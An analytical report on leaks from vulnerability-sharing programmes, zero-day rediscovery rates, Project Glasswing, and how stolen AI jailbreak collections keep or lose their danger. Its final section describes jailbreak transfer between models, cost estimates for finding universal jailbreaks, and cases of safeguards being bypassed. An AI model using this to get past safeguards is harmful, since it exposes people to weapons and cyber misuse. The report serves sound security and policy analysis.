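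Tsai also said that the exploit used in the February attacks looked the same as the one he had written, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Some of the malware contained the password "orange". The password is weaker evidence than Auriemma's data, because orange is an ordinary word. Tsai had also announced on Twitter in January that he had reported a very serious bug, so an attacker could have chosen the password as a joke.

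If Tsai's exploit leaked, the source could have been DEVCORE, Microsoft or a partner. No report describes anything like the Microsoft labels of 2012, which ruled out a leak by anyone who held the code before Microsoft. The resemblance would implicate the partners only if the January attackers had used different code. Otherwise, the attackers in the second wave could have copied the first. Microsoft said it had seen no sign of a leak from inside the company. Its inquiry focused on at least two Chinese partners, and several partners handed over detailed network logs, some without being asked. The company has announced no finding. The timing makes a leak plausible, but the public evidence does not show that one occurred.

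### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. Dustin Childs of ZDI, now part of the security company Trend Micro, gave Reuters the dates of the partner notices, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025).

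| Date in 2025 | Event | Distance from the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| mid-May | a researcher demonstrates the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin | about seven and a half weeks before |
| 24 June | first notice to MAPP partners | 14 days before |
| 3 July | second notice | 5 days before |
| 7 July | third notice; first known attacks | 1 day before |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases the first patch | – |
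| 18 July | a group begins using the flaws to spread ransomware | 10 days after |
| 20 July | Microsoft releases an emergency update | 12 days after |

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the early attempts to two groups that work for the Chinese state and a third probably based in China. China has denied involvement. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports that the security company Check Point also saw its first attempts on 7 July, against a major Western government. Windows Central (2025) dated the first attacks to 24 June, but it seems to have confused them with the first partner notice.

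Childs thought somebody in MAPP had most likely used the information to build the exploits. The experts who spoke to The Wire China were also struck by the timing and by several groups attacking at once. A rough calculation indicates how odd the timing was. If attackers had found the flaw independently and were equally likely to start on any of the roughly 53 days between the contest and the patch, the chance of their starting in the 14 days after the first notice would be about 26%, and on the last day about 2%.

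These figures make the case look stronger than it is. The attackers may have started earlier without anyone noticing, as Buckeye did with the NSA's tool. Microsoft also releases patches on a fixed day each month, so a group that already had the flaw might have hurried to use it before a release that might fix it. The three groups attacking together could have had a single source, such as a shared supplier that found the flaw independently.

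The notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch. These intervals match the programme's three tiers, so each notice was probably when a different group of partners was first told. Entry-level partners would have learned of the flaw on the day of the first known attacks. Someone with a proof of concept might have been able to prepare an attack within hours, but a leak from one of the two higher tiers would fit the dates better. It is unclear from the reports whether those tiers had Chinese members.

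The details could also have escaped in other ways. Anyone following the contest knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw, which gave skilled people a reason to look for it. Trend Micro ran the contest, so Childs's own organisation was another possible source, although ZDI had correctly denied being the source of the 2012 leak. ProPublica discovered that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version that the attackers targeted, so MAPP partners were not the only people in China with early access to information about its flaws. ProPublica found no evidence that the engineers had played any part in the attacks.

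A leak could explain the attacks of 7 July, but a complete patch on 8 July would probably have prevented many of the later ones. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025), that day's update only partly fixed the flaws, and attackers found ways around it. About a week later, researchers at the security firm Code White announced that they had reproduced the attack, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patches SharePoint Flaws as Hackers Rush to Exploit Them* (2025) describes a rapid rise in attacks from the weekend of 19 July. By then, attackers without access to MAPP could have worked from the patch. TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems for some Chinese* reports that as many as 400 organisations were targeted.

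A leak from MAPP may be the most likely single explanation for the first attacks, but the evidence is circumstantial. No public report has matched the attack code to the material that partners received, and such a match settled the argument in 2012. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed Microsoft's inquiry, but the company has not published a result.

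### China's reporting rule

The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among MAPP's partners in 2025. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see those reports.

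It is debatable whether a company "discovers" a flaw when Microsoft tells it about one. If it does, a partner told five or 14 days ahead under the old tiers would have had to report the flaw before the patch came out, while one told 24 hours ahead could have waited until afterwards. Twelve of the 19 companies also had agreements to supply flaws to a national database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of the twelve were in the database's top category, which requires at least 20 flaws a year, including three critical ones.

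There is some evidence that Chinese agencies pass such information to hackers. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded that the Ministry of State Security had probably given its own hacking teams details of serious flaws while delaying their publication. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days after the reporting rule took effect, though other things could explain the increase. In leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, executives discussed whether they could get details of a flaw from the Ministry of Public Security. This evidence makes it more believable that a flaw reported to the state would reach attackers, but it does not show that any partner reported the Exchange or SharePoint flaws.

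A Chinese partner could have strong reasons to pass on Microsoft's information even if its managers wanted to honour their non-disclosure agreement. A partner that breaks the agreement loses its place in the programme, but refusing the Chinese state could harm it much more.

### Microsoft's restrictions since 2025

On 20 August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had restricted access for partners in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. The change took effect in July, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). These partners would no longer receive proofs of concept. Windows Central reported that they would instead get a more general written description at the same time as the patch.

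Microsoft gave the reporting laws as its criterion for the change and did not accuse any partner. A company that had found no leaks might make the same change as a precaution. However, FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, argued that the decision appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers, and Windows Central wrote that Microsoft had evidently found leaks.

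The rules have changed again since then. Microsoft's programme now has four tiers, and companies subject to laws that require them to report vulnerabilities can join only the lowest. That tier gives them general information six hours before the patch, without a proof of concept, which is slightly more generous than the terms announced in August 2025. Other partners can get notice 24 hours or five days ahead, or join the invitation-only tier. Applicants must also declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. Chinese companies remain in the programme, and Microsoft's published partner list still includes at least ten of the 19 that The Wire China counted.

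### What agreements, expulsion and reduced detail can achieve

Under a non-disclosure agreement, honest recipients know what they may do, and the owner has grounds to act against dishonest ones. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses, which binds the companies that share jailbreaks through it, serves much the same purpose. An agreement best deters a company that values its place in the programme and expects to be caught if it breaks the terms. DPTech was caught partly because somebody put the code on a public website, where Auriemma could recognise it. A partner that secretly gave the same file to an intelligence service would have been much less likely to be caught.

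Microsoft expelled the company in 2012, 51 days after releasing the patch, but this could not undo the leak of the code. Expulsion kept details of later flaws from that company and presumably warned the other members. Microsoft's announcement mentioned no lawsuit or damages. The company is the only member Microsoft has publicly expelled from MAPP for leaking, and the two inquiries into far more harmful attacks ended without a public accusation. Microsoft removed two other Chinese companies, Huawei and Qihoo 360, because of American export controls.

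Excluding every company from a suspect country also has drawbacks. The Chinese companies protect many of Microsoft's customers in China, who would be easier to attack if those companies got no early warning. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thinks having Chinese partners also gives the United States a better view of China's abilities. Microsoft has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Beijing, although China provides only about 2% of its revenue.

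Cutting the detail and the notice period is the most reliable of the three measures, because it works even if Microsoft never identifies a leaker. A partner told six hours before the patch instead of five days has the information for 95% less time before the patch. If it reports the flaw to the government immediately, the government receives only a general description, a few hours before the patch. The 48-hour deadline in Chinese law also falls well after the patch, so a partner can comply without giving anyone an advantage. The drawback is that the partner's customers may have weaker protection for the first day or two, when attackers are studying the patch. The rule also classifies partners by the law that applies to them, so it does not protect against a dishonest employee at a company in the higher tiers.

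Notice periods would protect an AI findings repository less well than they protect MAPP. Most of what MAPP shares has to stay secret for two weeks at most, because the patch is then public. Dangerous-capability results and jailbreaks for downloaded models have no such date, so sending them later only postpones the risk. Sharing less detail would suit an AI repository better. A company that wants to block a jailbreak may need only a filter that detects it, and a government assessing how dangerous a model is can often use a score without seeing the answers it is based on.

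## How long a secret flaw stays dangerous: statistical studies

Details of flaws that leak from Microsoft's partner programme lose much of their value within weeks, because a patch is already on its way. Flaws in a spy agency's or exploit seller's store have no patch scheduled, so they stay open until somebody else finds and reports them or the software's maker happens to rewrite the faulty code.

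A theft adds most to the danger when a flaw is unfixed and no other attacker knows about it. Once the maker has released a patch, the thief can attack only the machines that lack it. If another attacker already has the flaw, its victims were at risk before the theft. Suppose a store holds 100 flaws, of which makers have fixed 40 and other attackers know 10 of the remaining 60. The theft then creates a wholly new danger for 50. That number shrinks over time. In 2017, two research groups tried to measure how quickly, and their rates differ by a factor of two or three.

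### RAND's study of a private store

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the sort of store that a thief would want, using records of 207 vulnerabilities spanning 14 years. The records came from a company that sells such flaws to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. Some experts believed that the US government's own store was about the same size.

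Outsiders found and disclosed an average of 5.76% of the flaws over a year and less than 1% over 90 days. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, as SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported.

If rediscovery at 5.76% a year were the only thing that ended a flaw's life, the average life would be about 17 years, not 6.9. Part of the gap probably comes from makers who unknowingly remove a flaw while upgrading their code, which RAND counted as the end of the flaw's life. The 6.9-year figure therefore matters more than the 5.76% to somebody holding a stolen store, since a flaw removed by accident is as useless on new versions as one fixed on purpose.

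The study's sample is small. RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of the flaws, or about 127, and it did not publish the underlying data.

RAND also measured how often flaws became public, but disclosure records can't show when a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government stockpiles worry more about secret discovery than about public disclosure.

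### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead studied flaws that people had reported to the software's maker. They looked for cases in which two separate parties reported the same flaw. For most of the software they counted only flaws of high or critical severity, but they also included medium ones for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

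Their first published version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Naked Security. People still quote that range, but the researchers soon found two mistakes. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that Google's database for the Chrome browser had misled them, because many reports it labelled as duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same thing twice. They also withdrew the July abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That figure rested on a guess about what the NSA held.

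The October revision, for which they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, has lower figures:

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | July 2015 – November 2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

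The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. In 2014 two teams independently found, within days of each other, a serious flaw called Heartbleed that had been in OpenSSL for years, but OpenSSL's records list only one of the teams as its discoverer.

Herr and colleagues could see a second report of a flaw only until the maker released a patch, because almost nobody reports a flaw that is already fixed. Their 12.7% is therefore not quite an annual rate, though they compare it with RAND's. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of the flaws within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The increase may have slowed because the remaining flaws are hard to find, or because patches had put an end to second reports.

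It matters which of these explanations is right. If people had kept rediscovering Chrome flaws at the first month's pace, they would have found 58% of them within a year (1 − 0.931^12). That figure is almost certainly too high, because people find the easy flaws first. But a flaw in a secret store gets no patch, so other people can keep finding it long after this study stopped counting.

### Why the two rates differ

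The most likely reason for the gap is that the two groups studied different flaws. An exploit company keeps flaws that work reliably and that it expects to last. A software maker's database holds whatever flaws people report, including those that several people find with the same testing tools. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures that offer some support for this. Outsiders duplicated 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. The flaws that an agency would most want may be duplicated even less often.

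The two studies also covered different software. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's study were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source code that anyone can read. RAND counted a match only when an outsider's discovery became public, but Herr and colleagues also counted private reports to the software's maker.

Older estimates of the rediscovery rate don't settle the matter. A 2005 study of Microsoft's security bulletins found just under 8%, and a 2013 study of Chrome found 4.6%. RAND's sample is the better match for a stolen intelligence store, while the duplicate reports are more relevant to a stolen bug database such as Mozilla's. Neither RAND's researchers nor those who studied the duplicate reports had access to a government's store, so applying their results to the NSA is a matter of judgement.

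### Five Windows flaws over four years

Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counted eight Windows vulnerabilities in the material the Shadow Brokers released in April 2017 and dated the theft to 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had patched three of the eight by the time of the theft. It patched a fourth in 2014, after attackers had used it. The other four stayed open until the NSA told Microsoft about them in early 2017. So four of the five flaws that were unpatched at the time of the theft stayed unpatched for roughly four years.

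If a fixed share r of flaws disappears each year, a set of five will have, on average, 5 × (1 − r)^4 left after four years. The same assumption also gives the chance that exactly four survive.

| Share lost each year | Expected survivors out of five | Chance that exactly four survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, RAND's rediscovery rate | 4.0 | 41% |
| 12.7%, the revised rate of Herr and colleagues | 2.9 | 24% |
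| 17.5%, the middle of their original range | 2.3 | 12% |

The actual result fits RAND's rate best, but the evidence is weak. Four survivors are 3.3 times as likely at RAND's 5.7% as at 17.5%, but only 1.7 times as likely as at the revised rate of 12.7%. Someone who began with no preference between RAND's rate and the revised one should end up about 63% confident in RAND's. One more discovery would have favored 17.5% over RAND's rate, because the chance of exactly three survivors is 29% at 17.5% and 22% at 5.7%.

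The five flaws are too few even to distinguish between two figures from RAND's study. If flaws lasted 6.9 years on average and disappeared at a constant rate, an average of 2.8 of the five would remain after four years.

The calculation also treats the five flaws as independent trials, but they were related. A single Microsoft update fixed the last four. Symantec found that two of the NSA's exploits used the same flaw, so Schneier's four may include one flaw twice. A researcher who had looked hard at that part of Windows in 2014 might have found several of them together.

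These five flaws were also not a random sample of the NSA's store. The Shadow Brokers chose what to publish, and outsiders don't know what share of the agency's flaws they had. In a footnote, Herr and colleagues calculate a rediscovery rate of 20% from the same five flaws and warn readers to treat it sceptically. A flaw can also stay unfixed after others have discovered it. The Chinese-linked group Buckeye was using one of the five in 2016, while Microsoft was still unaware of it.

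### Project Glasswing's backlog

In both studies, people did most of the searching, with help from automatic testing tools. AI models now do much more of the searching. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Some outsiders also used the model without permission. The partner companies search their own software for flaws. Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

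One of the flaws had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another, in the video software FFmpeg, had survived 16 years and more than five million automated tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Anyone who held a secret store of Firefox flaws at the time probably lost part of it. The average life of 6.9 years is therefore probably out of date, at least for software that somebody is searching with these models and whose maker fixes the flaws they find.

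Flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May 2026 the company had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The latest public figures date from 2 November and cover all severities, so they are comparable to a different set of May figures. Coopersmith (2026) quoted that set in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

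| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic said in May that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw and that it expected many more patches soon. By 2 November, maintainers had had at least 164 days to fix the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, they would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have gone to flaws reported later. But it could also be higher than these counts suggest, because Anthropic misses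 some fixes that maintainers don't announce and has since removed some duplicate findings from its totals.

The number of confirmed but unreported flaws has probably grown too. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers after such a review. The difference of 4,147 is an upper limit on this number because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had also received 3,225 findings without an outside check, and some of those will turn out to be false alarms.

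Critics read the same numbers more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes and noted that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, showed that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, a narrower category than the 629 flaws that maintainers had patched. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck is right that the load falls on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not vulnerabilities.

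About 1,650 ledger entries are marked "duplicate", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as a finding that repeats another of the company's own. The count therefore doesn't measure rediscovery by outsiders, although VulnCheck also treated it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Better evidence comes from an earlier VulnCheck analysis, which found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report of the flaw. In one case, a firm called AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases make faster rediscovery believable, but they don't give a rate.

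The ledger might eventually supply one. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but anyone can use it to check them once they are public. Researchers could then compare Anthropic's dates with the dates on which other people reported the same flaws.

Until then, the backlog is itself a vulnerability store, and probably an attractive one. It holds details of thousands of flaws in software that much of the internet relies on, and its contents are spread among Anthropic, six security firms and hundreds of projects.

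### What faster rediscovery takes away from a thief

Whether faster rediscovery makes a stolen store less valuable depends on how long the thief needs it. Suppose a thief takes 100 working exploits. The flaws they rely on could disappear at 5.7% a year, as in RAND's study, or AI-driven searching and patching could remove half of them each year, a hypothetical rate.

Faster rediscovery greatly reduces what a spy who wants quiet access for five years can get from the 100 exploits. Their combined working time over that period falls by 68%, from about 433 exploit-years at the slow rate to 140 at the fast one. A criminal gang that attacks everyone it can reach within two weeks faces a deadline but loses little, because 97 of the exploits still work at the end of that time. Faster rediscovery could even increase the harm if it leads a patient thief to use everything at once, though a burst of attacks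 is also easier to detect.

This example assumes that finding a flaw leads to fixing it. Glasswing's figures suggest a long delay between the two, and WannaCry spread through machines that lacked a two-month-old patch. If AI models rediscovered every flaw in a stolen store within a month but maintainers took a year to fix them, the thief could still exploit the flaws during that year. A second finder who attacks people instead of reporting the flaw adds to the danger.

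AI may do more to reduce a store's value by making flaws plentiful. A thief gains little from a stolen flaw if the same model would have found an equally good one for a few dollars. The total danger could then rise even though each theft adds less to it. Stolen exploit code may lose value in the same way. RAND found that developers typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so stealing one used to save several weeks of skilled work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build exploits from public clues about a flaw, which also makes it harder to keep the flaw secret while a fix is under way.

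A list of confirmed flaws would keep some of its value even then, because checking is now the slow step. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of Anthropic's candidate flaws. A thief who took the confirmed ones would not have to check them or sort them by severity. The advantage may be modest, since an attacker can test a flaw by trying it and does not have to write a careful report for a maintainer.

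Faster rediscovery probably lowers the value of a store to intelligence services, which have the most to lose if flaws stay useful only briefly. It protects much less against a quick criminal attack like WannaCry. It also helps only against a thief who copies the store once, because an intruder who stays inside for 20 months, as F5's did, sees new flaws as they arrive.

Keeping fewer flaws secret reduces what a thief can take. Since 26 October 2026, according to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. Its maintainers made the change because of the number of reports, but it also leaves them with fewer secrets to guard.

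### Why known breaches give no breach rate

The studies help to estimate how much harm a theft would do, but not how likely one is. The six known thefts between about 2013 and 2025 were from the CIA, the NSA, Trenchant, Microsoft, Mozilla and F5. Calculating a yearly risk would require dividing the total number of thefts by the combined years that all the stores existed, and no one has counted all the thefts or the stores.

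The count of thefts is too low by an unknown amount. The CIA admitted that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files, and Microsoft's breach stayed secret for more than four years. Attack statistics are also too low, and Google warns that its yearly figures for zero-days cover only those that somebody detected and disclosed.

The number of stores is even less certain, because nobody publishes a list of the agencies, contractors, brokers and software makers that keep them. US officials have long refused to say how many exploits the government holds, though one outside estimate put the NSA's stock at between 50 and 250 flaws.

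The estimated risk of theft depends heavily on how many stores exist and how many thefts stay hidden. Six known thefts in 13 years would mean a risk of about 0.9% per store per year if there were 50 stores worldwide and no hidden thefts. With 500 stores and no hidden thefts, the risk would be about 0.09%. With 50 stores and only one theft in five becoming public, it would be about 4.6%. The highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest, and nothing in the public record rules out any of the three.

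Microsoft's partner programme comes closest to having a known denominator for a leak rate. It has run since 2008 and has had about 100 members, at least in recent years, which gives up to 1,800 member-years. There has been one proven leak in that time, or three if leaks by members also led to the Exchange and SharePoint attacks. Even here the rate is a minimum, because other leaks may have gone unnoticed.

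## Whether AI findings lose their danger as software flaws do: experiments

A stolen software flaw loses its value as people install the patch. Some material in an AI findings repository would lose its danger faster, but other material, such as instructions for making a weapon, would stay dangerous permanently.

### Five kinds of content

How much a theft matters depends on what the thief takes. A repository is likely to hold five kinds of material.

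| Content | What a thief gains | Can the developer remove the danger? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak inputs | immediate misuse of one model, possibly of others | mostly, on hosted models; no, on downloaded ones | hours to withdraw a model, days or weeks to fix it |
| General descriptions of a weakness | a starting point for new jailbreaks | only by defending against the whole type | disputed; possibly a long time |
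| Harmful outputs kept as evidence | the dangerous information itself | no | never |
| Test questions with answers | expert knowledge, and a way to cheat on the test | it can replace the test but not take back the answers | as long as it takes to write a new test |
| Bare capability scores | a guide to which model to use or attack | no, but scores go out of date | months, as new models appear |

A general description of a jailbreak can remain useful after the jailbreak itself stops working. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. They expected that anyone who could adapt the method could still exploit the underlying weakness. Timm and most of the other contributors work at FAR.AI, the research organisation that Gleave leads.

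Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has said fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they think a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views could be right, since blocking one class is much easier than making a model resist all jailbreaks.

Harmful outputs are the worst thing to lose if they contain something a thief could not easily find elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they can. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a sensitive virology procedure. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A stored answer is probably less useful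 to a thief than access to the model, because it can't help when something goes wrong in the laboratory. In the institute's laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more often were more likely to succeed, though they may also have been more determined.

Test questions can be sensitive for the same reason. The institute has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so an answer key would contain much that many specialists don't know. The institute publishes scores but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Stolen answers also make a test useless for measuring any model exposed to them.

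A score alone is the least useful finding to a thief. It may show which model is easiest to misuse, but FAR.AI already publishes that for four leading models. Scores for unreleased systems are more sensitive, at least until the developer releases those systems.

### Whether a jailbreak for one model works on others

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 possible jailbreaks on four models. They built the jailbreaks from 67 components, taken mostly from public sources. A computer made 1,000 by combining components at random, and experts put together the other 500. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

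| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

These totals set a minimum for how many jailbreaks worked on more than one model. The counts of expert-made jailbreaks that were universal on Grok and on Gemini add up to 616, but there were only 500 in all, so at least 116 were universal on both. A thief who held one that worked on Gemini therefore had at least an even chance that it would also work on Grok, though perhaps in a different area. None of the 500 was universal on the other two models.

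Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak works on a second model depends on how strong it is against the first and how similarly the two models represent text internally. If so, the entries a repository grades as most severe may also be the most likely to work on other companies' models.

Jailbreaks also transfer between very different models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which they transferred from open models to closed ones and from small models to large ones. In its own example, a jailbreak made for a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small downloadable models that worked on frontier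 systems. None of these sources gives a general transfer rate, and the four-model test suggests that there isn't one, because the result depends so much on how well the second model is defended.

Because jailbreaks may transfer between models, a developer has less power to repair the damage from a leak. If someone steals a jailbreak from Anthropic, Anthropic can fix its own model, but the same text may still work on a competitor's. A thief can share the jailbreak with anyone, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes on CBRN weapons don't clearly let an honest researcher warn a second company about a jailbreak that affects it too.

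### How long jailbreaks keep working

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the White House put the model under export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

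Repairing the model took longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and restored access on 1 July. The 19 days included discussions with the government, so they are an upper limit on the repair time. The classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often.

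Unlike a good software patch, which removes a flaw completely, this repair works nearly all the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The real risk is probably much lower, because Anthropic puts the failure rate below 1% and says the model's answers in those cases may be too vague to help an attacker. A hundred attempts at the same thing would also be conspicuous.

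Developers could work faster than Anthropic did. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. Someone planning serious harm spends most of their time on other work, so a jailbreak that lasts a day might yield only a few useful answers. But the paper notes that a tester with many requests ready could get through all of them before the patch. A thief who prepared in advance would be more like the tester. The 24-hour routine also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak.

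The best measurements of change over time come from older data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Nine months later, the share of jailbreaks it missed had risen from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining, which needed no new human labels, cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000.

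Even the neglected detector still caught about 94% of the jailbreaks nine months later, evidently because new jailbreaks resembled old ones. This is encouraging for a developer that has lost a collection. But Piet and colleagues studied single-message jailbreaks written by hand, used votes on a public website to simulate how often people would try each one, and assumed that nobody was trying to get around the detector. A thief could reword the stolen entries until they got through, so the detector would probably do worse against them.

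Known jailbreaks can keep working much longer when a developer makes less effort. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute needed only 10 minutes of an expert's time to get past a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, because a publicly known weakness still worked.

A new version of a model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Experts had made ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3, and Timm and colleagues found none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had a similar number or more in the other four areas. Using results from a public competition, the institute also found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes resistance mainly to how much work the developer puts into it.

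Developers' bounty programmes should be the best source on how long jailbreaks last, since the developer knows when each report arrived and when the method stopped working. But the programmes that cover CBRN weapons keep their findings confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and want their proposed clearinghouse to publish how long fixes take. The Fable case is a single example of a repair, made under extraordinary government pressure, and most repairs are probably slower.

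### How much a new jailbreak costs

If a new jailbreak takes little effort to develop, a thief gains little by stealing one. The UK AI Security Institute also tested a second model for biological misuse, released six months after the one that was jailbroken in 10 minutes. An expert needed more than seven hours to jailbreak it and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to take far longer. It had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the forbidden information they drew out was about as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

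FAR.AI's estimates cover a much wider range. At the rates in its random search, an attacker would need to try about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, estimates that a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $24 on Grok. Of the experts' combinations, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, far higher rates than in the random search.

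The $14,000 figure for the other two models is less certain. It is a statistical lower limit for someone using FAR.AI's tools, which left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Those methods cost more to run but can be more powerful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks.

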